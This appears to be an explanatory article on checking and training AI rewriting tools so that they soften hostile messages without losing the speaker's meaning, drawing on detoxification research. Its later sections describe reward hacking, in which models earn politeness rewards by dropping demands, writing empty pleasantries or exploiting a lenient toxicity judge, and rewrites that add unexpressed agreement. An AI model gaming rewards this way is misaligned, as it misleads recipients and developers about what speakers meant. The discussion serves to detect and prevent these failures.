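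A rewrite can also weaken a message without changing its topic. "Ban them" and "Perhaps the rules could be a little stricter" would probably both belong under the study's "Stricter gun laws" label. Because the groups came from embeddings, the test may also miss the same small but important changes that a similarity score misses.

A better analysis would compare each original message with its accepted rewording. The researchers had both, so readers could have marked which side each version took, how strongly, and what it demanded, without knowing which was the original. The researchers could then have counted how many messages lost each of these. They have made anonymised chat texts public, so someone else may be able to do this.

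### Better checks and what they miss

Embedding similarity still has a modest use because it takes little compute to run on every message. A very low score can reveal that a rewrite has changed the subject, but a high score should never be enough to approve a rewrite.

Entailment is a stricter test. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An operator can have a model check for entailment in both directions. If the original entails the rewrite, the rewrite has added nothing, and if the rewrite entails the original, it has left nothing out.

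"Ban them" is an order, though, so it is neither true nor false, and the operator has to turn it into a report, such as "The speaker wants guns banned", before checking entailment. Contempt is even harder to express this way. The models that judge entailment can also fail on unfamiliar text. When Frias tested one, it ranked a faithful rewrite above a distorted one 83 per cent of the time on the first set of texts, but only 53 per cent of the time on a set written separately, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

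Ratings of stance and strength address the main risk more directly. Raters or a model label each message as for a ban, against it or unclear, and rate how strongly it takes that position. A score for positive or negative tone can't replace these ratings, because two messages can take the same side in different tones. *Helping users discover perspectives* (2020) gives two statements against legal abortion, one of which calls legalisation a "terrible idea" while the other calls keeping abortion illegal "a very good idea". Stance ratings miss changes to the speaker's reasons, however, because a rewrite can support the same policy with an argument the speaker rejects.

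The checker can also list everything the rewrite commits the speaker to that the original did not, including compliments, concessions, promises, offers and factual claims. A second list should cover what the rewrite removed. These lists give the speaker something specific to approve or refuse, but they can miss what a sentence implies. For example, "I can see you care a lot about this" contains no promise, but a recipient may infer that the speaker is open to compromise.

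Blind readers can pick up what a message implies. They see the rewrite and the surrounding conversation, but not the original, and answer a few questions about what the writer wants, which side the writer is on and how firmly, and what the writer thinks of the recipient. The operator compares their answers with what the speaker says they meant.

Another group should read the original, because people misunderstand unedited messages too. If 70 per cent of that group identify the speaker's demand and 65 per cent of the rewrite's readers do, the rewrite has kept the demand almost as clear, but if only 10 per cent of the rewrite's readers do, it has obscured the demand. Strangers are still imperfect substitutes for the recipient, because a former partner may see a threat in a phrase that looks harmless to everyone else.

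The speaker knows best what they meant, but it is better to ask them a day after sending, when they are less likely to be angry or in a hurry. Ideally, they would also have noted their main point before seeing any suggestion, since the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that a rewrite can change what people think. The follow-up should ask "Did this say what you meant?" separately from "Are you glad you sent it?" Only the first question measures whether the meaning survived, and someone who has calmed down might answer no to it and yes to the second.

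### How the two rewrites score

The scores below are illustrative. They come from no experiment and only show how the checks could differ for the example message.

| Check | Original | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity to the original, 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Original entails the rewrite | – | Mostly: "gun owners" is a guess | No |
| Rewrite entails the original | – | Mostly: the demand survives as a wish | No |
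| Side | For a ban | For a ban | Unclear |
| Strength, 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Added commitments | – | 1 | 2 |
| Claims or demands removed | – | 0 | 2 |
| Blind readers who identify the demand, out of 20 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| Blind readers who notice contempt, out of 20 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| "It said what I meant", next day, 1 to 5 | – | 4 | 2 |

With these numbers, both rewrites would pass a similarity threshold of 0.75, though the blind readers clearly distinguish them. An operator should set a minimum for each part of the message and reject a rewrite that falls below any of them. Averaging the checks into one score would let B's passing similarity partly make up for the missing demand.

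A rewrite should leave the speaker's claim, side and demand intact. A softening tool is meant to change strength and attitude, so the operator has to decide how large a change in each is acceptable and tell speakers. A speaker may have wanted the tool to lower the strength from 5 to 3, but should at least know if most readers no longer notice the contempt.

Before launch, the operator should test the checks on rewrites with deliberate errors: "ban" changed to "regulate", "must" to "should", a missing "not", or a pickup time moved from three o'clock to four. The test should also include faithful rewrites in entirely different words, since a check that rejects everything would also catch every error. People who had no part in designing the checks should write these texts. Frias tried to repair the faulty system by taking shared words into account. The repaired version reached 75 per cent accuracy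 on the project's own test texts, but only 53 per cent on texts from a separate writing session.

A developer can also use these measures as rewards in training, but the operator should then keep some checks out of training to show whether the model has learned to score well on the rewarded measures without preserving the speaker's meaning.

### Checks after launch

Real messages contain slang, old quarrels and private jokes that no test set covers, so checking has to continue after launch. The operator should regularly draw a random sample of rewrites from speakers who have agreed to have their drafts reviewed, and have reviewers look for serious distortions. A distortion is serious if the rewrite drops or reverses the speaker's claim, position or demand, or adds a commitment that the recipient might act on. Volunteers may write more carefully than other people, so the true rate of serious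 distortions could be higher than the sample suggests.

The sample also needs to be large enough to detect rare distortions. If reviewers find no serious distortions in n randomly chosen rewrites, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. They would need 300 clean rewrites to claim a rate below 1 per cent, and 3,000 to claim one below 0.1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a tool that makes a million rewrites a day would produce 10,000 serious distortions daily.

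Refusals are easier to track. Users of the gun-control assistant turned down about a third of its suggestions. A sudden rise in refusals after an update, or a large difference between groups, is worth investigating, though a rate similar to the gun-control assistant's wouldn't prove that a tool works. If members of one group refuse 33 per cent of 500 suggestions and members of another refuse 45 per cent of 500, the gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 18. The interval would be wider if a few people accounted for many of the refusals.

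The gap could mean that the tool misunderstands the second group's way of writing, or that this group writes more messages with demands that the suggestions tend to drop. Blind readers can help find out which. The comparison between groups is separate from checking whose messages the tool flags. A low refusal rate is less informative, because people often accept suggestions without much thought. Automatic tools have no refusals to count, but the operator can track how often speakers cancel a rewrite or turn the tool off.

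Both people should have an easy way to complain. The speaker could tap "This isn't what I meant", and the recipient could report a message that doesn't fit the rest of the conversation. Complaints reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how common errors are. With an incoming filter, the speaker never sees the rewrite and the recipient may never open the original, so the worst distortions may produce no complaints.

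The operator should decide before launch what would make it switch the tool off, because agreeing on a limit will be harder once many people use the tool. Someone who isn't responsible for the tool's growth should have the authority to switch it off.

Suppose the limit is a 2 per cent rate of serious distortions, and reviewers find 6 in a sample of 300. That matches the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 4 per cent. In a game chat, the operator could leave the tool on while reviewers check more messages. A mistake between separated parents could affect a child's care, so the operator should switch the tool off there until a larger sample shows that the rate is below the limit. If a rewrite hides a threat or reverses a demand even once, the operator should suspend that kind of rewrite until it has found the cause.

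Switching off works differently for each design. A rephrasing assistant can stop making suggestions. An automatic tool can send the original or, where the platform's rules forbid that, block the message and tell the speaker. An incoming filter can cover each suspect message with a warning and let the recipient decide when to open the original, because it shouldn't suddenly expose its user to everything it was hiding.

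## Training a model to keep the speaker's intent

A developer who wants rewrites like A should set a minimum score for fidelity and reward calmness only when a rewrite meets it. Systems for rewriting hostile text have usually added or multiplied their scores for fidelity and calmness, so a very calm rewrite can score highest even if it has lost the speaker's point. Researchers have since tried minimum scores for choosing between rewrites and for training, with fairly encouraging results. But none of the studies below trained a model on what real speakers said they meant.

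### Calmness with a minimum for fidelity

Let x be the speaker's draft and y a possible rewrite. C(y) is how calm the rewrite is and F(x, y) is its fidelity to the draft, both from 0 to 1. The operator chooses a minimum fidelity, t. The tool's task is then:

> Maximise C(y), subject to F(x, y) ≥ t.

The original is always one of the candidates and has a fidelity of 1, so the tool always has something it can send. With invented scores and t = 0.85, the example message looks like this:

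| Version | Calmness | Fidelity | Product | Average | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Rewrite A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Rewrite B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.825 | No |

The product and the average both favour B. The constraint rules B out, and A wins because it is calmer than the original.

Changing the weights only partly solves the problem. If fidelity counts for 60 per cent and calmness for 40, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.80. But a perfectly calm rewrite with a fidelity of 0.71 would score 0.826, which is higher than A. With any fixed weights, the tool can still make up for some lost meaning by making the rewrite calmer.

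The constraint also has drawbacks. The choice of rewrite depends on t. At 0.95 only the original qualifies, and at 0.65 B wins again. A developer can set t to the lowest score at which speakers still say a rewrite expresses what they meant. The rule also gives no credit for fidelity above the minimum, so a model may learn to give up as much meaning as the rule allows. Ranking the permitted rewrites partly by fidelity reduces this pressure. A rewrite can also pass on a single fidelity score while omitting the speaker's demand, so the claim, side and demand each need their own minimum.

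*AMEND* (Wang, 2026) builds such a rule into a system for removing toxicity. A small language model writes candidates under three instructions: replace only the offending words, change the tone but keep the stance, or rephrase the whole sentence. The model then scores each candidate for toxicity, meaning and fluency without being shown which instruction produced it. The system discards any candidate that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency, even if that leaves none, and ranks the rest, giving toxicity the most weight.

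On 100 toxic sentences, choosing among the three candidates scored 0.589 on a combined measure, compared with 0.539 for the best single instruction. Of the chosen candidates, 57 per cent came from replacing only the offending words. But Wang does not report results for ranking the same candidates without the minimums, so the gain may simply come from having more candidates. The combined measure is also calculated by multiplying scores, and its score for meaning is based on how many words a rewrite shares with a human's version.

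### What text detoxification left out

Text detoxification is the task of rewriting abusive text in acceptable language while keeping its meaning. Early systems had few examples to learn from, because people rarely write the same message both rudely and politely. For *ParaDetox* (2022), Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues paid online workers to produce such pairs. In a typical pair, "this moron" becomes "this person". Some workers rewrote toxic sentences, and others checked that the new versions kept the meaning and removed the offence. The resulting dataset has more than 12,000 toxic sentences, each with at least one polite version.

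Workers could also mark a sentence as impossible to rewrite because removing the offence would change its meaning, and the researchers left these sentences out of the dataset. One was "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", where the insult is most of the message. The example message probably belongs with them, since it contains no swear word and offends through its accusation. A model trained on ParaDetox therefore has few examples of the cases that matter most in an argument. Some workers also replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, so a model could learn to replace "dead kids" in the same way.

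Logacheva and colleagues scored systems by multiplying three automatic measures: the absence of toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency. This joint score barely correlated with human judgement. CondBERT, an older system, scored 0.62, close to the 0.66 for human rewrites, but human judges found only 15 per cent of its outputs acceptable on all three counts. It changed "your types of examples are idiotic" to say that the examples are "very interesting". The judges accepted 76 per cent of outputs from the best model trained on ParaDetox.

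*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes an entry in a detoxification contest covering 15 languages, warns that people may see excessive rewriting as censorship and that it can strip a message of its core purpose. But the contest still called for a "neutral tone", which is a poor goal for someone who is taking a side.

Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024) went beyond removing insults. In *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, they used GPT-4 to rewrite about 2,000 Reddit replies with six techniques for sounding receptive: hedging, asking for elaboration, stating common ground, acknowledging, agreeing and thanking. Raters found the rewrites more receptive than the originals, by an average of 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3. Rewrites that used agreement had the highest average, at 1.71.

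The replies came from people who disagreed with the comment they were answering. The phrases the model added most often included "I agree that", "I also believe" and "thank you for". Software classified fewer than 3 per cent of the rewrites as contradicting the original, but Kambhatla and colleagues note that it did not check for invented content. They excluded the most toxic replies because most of these could not be reframed without significantly changing their meaning. They also acknowledge a trade-off between making a reply more receptive and preserving its meaning.

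### Reinforcement learning for rewriting

In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined human examples with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's text and makes the model more likely to produce text that scores well. They started with 2,186 pairs, a fifth of the ParaDetox training set, and discarded those where the original and the rewrite had a similarity below 0.5. They used the remaining 2,011 pairs to train two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate the human rewrites.

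The next stage needed only toxic sentences, with no human rewrites. It used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several rewrites of one sentence, four in this case.
2. A reward function scores each rewrite.
3. The method subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the rewrite's "advantage".
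4. Training makes rewrites with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Limits on each update, and a penalty for moving far from the starting model, keep training stable.

The reward was λ × (probability that the rewrite is non-toxic) + (similarity to the original), and λ = 5 worked best. On ParaDetox, where all scores were automatic, the larger model's joint score was 69.6 out of 100, compared with 65.4 for the same model trained only to imitate all the human rewrites. The share of non-toxic outputs rose from 86 to 96 per cent, while similarity fell from 83.1 to 82.4.

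Raising λ from 1 to 5 made more outputs non-toxic but lowered similarity from 84.5 to 82.4. A small average loss can also include large losses in individual rewrites. The researchers' prompt for untrained models contains a sample rewrite that loses much of the original's meaning. The original accuses the Catholic Church of welcoming unrepentant rapists more readily than a married gay man, but the rewrite says only that the church "is full of unrighteous people".

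To see how the reward affects training, suppose a model given the example message produces A, B and an unchanged copy. The table compares two rewards for these outputs, using the earlier calmness scores in place of non-toxicity and fidelity in place of similarity. The first reward is like the one Yu and colleagues used. The second equals calmness, or 0 if fidelity is below 0.85.

| Candidate | 5C + F | Advantage | Reward with a minimum | Advantage |
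|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 2.00 | −1.35 | 0.20 | −0.34 |
| Rewrite A | 4.40 | +0.31 | 0.70 | +1.36 |
| Rewrite B | 5.45 | +1.04 | 0 | −1.02 |

The additive reward pushes the model towards B more than three times as strongly as towards A. Using the minimum as the reward instead makes B less likely and A much more likely.

The additive reward would do less harm if the detector classified both rewrites as non-toxic, because A would then score higher for its fidelity. A developer who replaces a toxicity detector with a score for warmth or calmness loses this protection, since B can always increase its reward by being nicer.

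If every candidate in a group falls below the minimum, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. Training on good examples first makes this less likely. When Yu and colleagues skipped that stage, the joint score fell to 52.7.

#### Minimums inside the reward

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a model that suggests edits the writer can accept or reject one by one. Each edit must keep the sentence similar enough to the original, keep it fluent, and change words in a pattern that resembles human editing. They set the minimum similarity so that 99 per cent of edits in a large collection of human revisions would meet it. Half of the reward is the share of edits that meet all three requirements, and the other half depends on how appropriate the argument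 becomes after applying only those edits.

They also trained a version that they rewarded for appropriateness alone:

| Model | Arguments that became appropriate | Similarity to the original | Edits passing all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.71 | 54% |
| Rewarded for appropriateness alone | 90% | 0.33 | 32% |
| Rewarded with the three tests | 42% | 0.74 | 67% |

The tests prevented the collapse in similarity between the rewrites and the originals, but the model made barely more arguments appropriate in a single round than it had before training. An operator who requires rewrites to keep the speaker's meaning should expect some messages to stay harsh.

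The same approach has worked outside text editing. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) describes training a speech model with a reward for expressive delivery, which falls to zero when too many of the spoken words are wrong.

Ziegenbein and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, which can miss a reversed demand, so a softening tool needs stricter tests.

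### Training on what speakers meant

The speaker is the best judge of what a message was supposed to say, provided that the developer asks before any suggestion can influence the answer. With volunteers who have agreed to share their drafts, data collection could work like this:

1. The speaker writes a draft, then notes what the recipient should know or do after reading it. They also mark anything they don't want to lose.
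2. The tool shows two or three rewrites beside the original, in random order.
3. The speaker sends one, edits one or keeps the original. For each rewrite they refuse, they can choose a reason: it drops their point, adds something they don't mean, is too weak, or just isn't how they talk.
4. Blind readers say what they think the writer wants and how calm the message is.

The developer compares the readers' answers with the speaker's note to find which rewrites meet the minimum, then pairs better versions with worse ones. If the speaker of the example message wanted to sound less harsh but still demand a ban, the pairs would rank A above the original and the original above B. The second pair is easy to forget. Zhang and colleagues always preferred the rewrite, which makes sense for a model's own output but would train a softening tool to treat any rewrite as an improvement.

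Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a pair in which A is better than B, training tries to increase:

> log σ( β log [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] )

Here π(A|x) is the probability the model gives A for draft x, and π₀(A|x) is that probability before training. The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, σ gives 0.8, because the model now favours A over B more than it did before training.

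DPO trains a model to prefer the better of two rewrites, but it can't guarantee that a rewrite meets a minimum standard. The developer has to make sure that no rewrite below that standard is labeled the better one in a pair, and the finished tool should still check each rewrite before showing it.

#### What edits and acceptances can teach

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train a model on users' edits to its text. A developer can train the model to produce the edited version, to prefer the edited version to its own, or to minimise how much users edit. The second method is useful when a user fixes only the worst part, because the edited text is then better but still not ideal. Each method has different strengths, and combining them worked best in tests with simulated users.

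Training a softening tool to minimise users' edits would be risky, because any suggestion the user left unchanged would count as perfect. People often accept suggestions out of convenience and rarely edit them, so nearly everything they sent would look perfect, including B. Acceptance should count in a rewrite's favour only if the rewrite also matches the speaker's earlier note.

Edits can also mislead a model trained on them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied doctors' corrections to AI-written notes from 30,000 medical appointments. They estimate that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes contained something the model could not have known from its input, such as a recent test result. Training on these notes risks teaching a model to make up test results. In an experiment with partly simulated edits, training on all the edits increased unsupported content.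 Removing unsupported and purely personal edits before training kept much of the benefit and avoided most of the harm.

A model trained on speakers' edits could learn to invent facts. For example, a speaker might add "My cousin was shot last year" to the model's rewrite of an angry message. That is a good edit for this speaker, but a model that learned from it might make up similar events in other people's messages. The developer should train only on the parts of an edit that the speaker's draft or note supports. If one person dislikes semicolons, the developer should save that preference in the person's own settings instead of training the shared model on it.

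#### Why recipients can't be the only judges

Recipients can say which message they would rather receive, but they can't tell whether it is true to a draft they haven't seen. A model trained only on their approval would learn to write B. The high ratings for added agreement in the Reddit study are some evidence for this.

Ziegenbein and colleagues found something similar when they fed their model's output back to it for 11 rounds. The share of appropriate arguments rose from 42 to 66 per cent, and similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Three raters comparing the revised arguments' overall quality still ranked the eleventh-round version first 82 per cent of the time. Recipients' ratings are therefore a good way to measure calmness, but a developer should use them only to choose among rewrites that meet the minimum for fidelity.

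### Five rules for the model

**The model may leave a message alone.** The training data should include examples where "no change" is the right answer, both forceful but fair messages and messages that nobody could soften without changing the point. The sentences that ParaDetox workers said they couldn't rewrite would be a good start. Because the original always meets the fidelity minimum, a model could learn to leave every message unchanged, so the developer should count how often it fails to make an easy improvement.

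**The model must not add agreement or sympathy that the speaker hasn't expressed.** The developer can make pairs of rewrites that are identical except for an added "I see your point", and train the model to prefer the one without it. For speakers who did express respect, other pairs should train the model to prefer the rewrite that keeps it, or the model may learn to delete all warmth. Acknowledgement can still help a conversation, so the tool could ask the speaker, "Is there anything in their message you agree with?" and base any acknowledgement on the answer.

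**The model keeps demands and accusations that are the point of the message.** Speakers' notes show which ones are. For each good rewrite, the developer can create damaged copies, like those used to test the fidelity checks, and mark them as worse. The copies should be as polite and fluent as the good rewrite, so the model can't use style to tell which is better.

**The model asks when the speaker's intent is unclear.** In Rewrite A, the tool guesses who "you people" are when it could have asked. To train a model to ask, a developer can collect drafts whose meaning depends on who wrote them and reward the model for asking a short question. Each question needs a small penalty, or the model will ask about everything. If the penalty is 0.1 for a question and 1 for a wrong guess, asking is worthwhile when the chance of guessing wrong is above 10 per cent. An automatic tool that can't ask should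 leave the unclear words as they are.

**It explains each change.** The model that Ziegenbein and colleagues trained lists the old words, the new words and one of four reasons, such as "Toxic Emotions". The reason describes a fault in the draft, but the speaker also needs to know what the recipient will no longer learn. For A, the explanation could be "Turns your order into a wish and says 'gun owners' instead of 'you people'." During training, a separate check should compare the explanation with the two texts and penalise any change of substance that it omits.

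### Prompting or training

A developer can put all five rules in a prompt on the first day, and a prompt is far easier to publish and correct than a trained model. Training makes more sense when a good prompt keeps failing in the same way, or when the tool has to use a small model that runs on the speaker's phone.

Ziegenbein and colleagues gave their prompt to two larger commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both since superseded. Their small trained model passed all three tests on 67 per cent of edits, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-5 and 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5. But the trained model had an advantage, because it had been rewarded in training for passing the same tests. GPT-5 made 62 per cent of arguments appropriate, compared with 42 per cent for the trained model. When people rated individual edits, the trained model scored only slightly higher than the same model before training,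 and the difference was statistically significant only for fluency.

So a developer can reasonably start by having a strong current model write several candidates and rejecting those that fail the fidelity checks. This takes time. Even the faster version of Wang's system made more than nine model requests per message and took 38 seconds on a local computer, which is too slow for a chat. The developer could later train a smaller model on the rewrites that passed the checks.

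The evidence for the different parts of this approach varies:

| Part | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Minimum scores when choosing a rewrite | Wang tested a full system, using automatic scores only |
| Minimum scores in the training reward | Ziegenbein and colleagues tested them with automatic scores and human raters |
| Learning from edits | Misra and colleagues tested it with simulated users |
| Filtering edits before training | Jeong and colleagues tested it on medical notes with partly simulated edits |
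| Asking speakers what they meant, then training on the answers | Proposed here |
| Training the five rules together | Proposed here, though existing systems can already reject every candidate or give reasons for edits |

### Signs that training has gone wrong

Reward hacking means that a model earns high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the reward without doing the task better. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes image generators whose reward keeps rising while their pictures develop flaws and garish colours. In a softening tool, the politeness score would rise while fewer blind readers could identify the speaker's demand. The developer should stop training when this happens.

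Length is another useful sign, because a model can avoid offending anyone by writing short, empty pleasantries. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a study of training models not to flatter users, reports that a simple version of GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, as the answers shrank and the model moved far from its starting point. Setting a minimum length stabilised training. This wouldn't be enough for a softening tool, since a model could fill the space with compliments. The developer should also watch for stock phrases such as "I understand your frustration".

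The model may also exploit a lenient judge. When Yu and colleagues raised λ above 5, their model's outputs scored as slightly more toxic on the final test. They suspect that the detector used in the reward missed subtle toxicity that the test's detector caught. This is another reason to keep some checks out of training.

As a model drifts towards neutrality, readers can't tell which side the speaker is on in a growing share of its rewrites. A quick test is to give the model one of its own rewrites. It should usually answer that no change is needed. If it softens the rewrite, and then softens the result again, it hasn't been trained to stop at the right point.

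Averages can hide over-softening of particular groups' messages. Suppose rewrites for 90 per cent of speakers have an average fidelity of 0.95, while rewrites for the other 10 per cent, who write in another dialect, average 0.60. The overall average is 0.915, which is above a minimum of 0.85. The developer should apply the minimum to every message and report fidelity, lost demands and refusals separately for each group.

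Cleaning the data can cause this problem. When Yu and colleagues raised the similarity filter on their training pairs from 0.5 to 0.6, performance fell, perhaps because the stricter filter removed difficult examples. If a similarity model handles a dialect poorly, the same filter could remove most of its speakers' messages from training. The developer should check whose messages a filter would discard and have people who speak the dialect review those messages before any are deleted.
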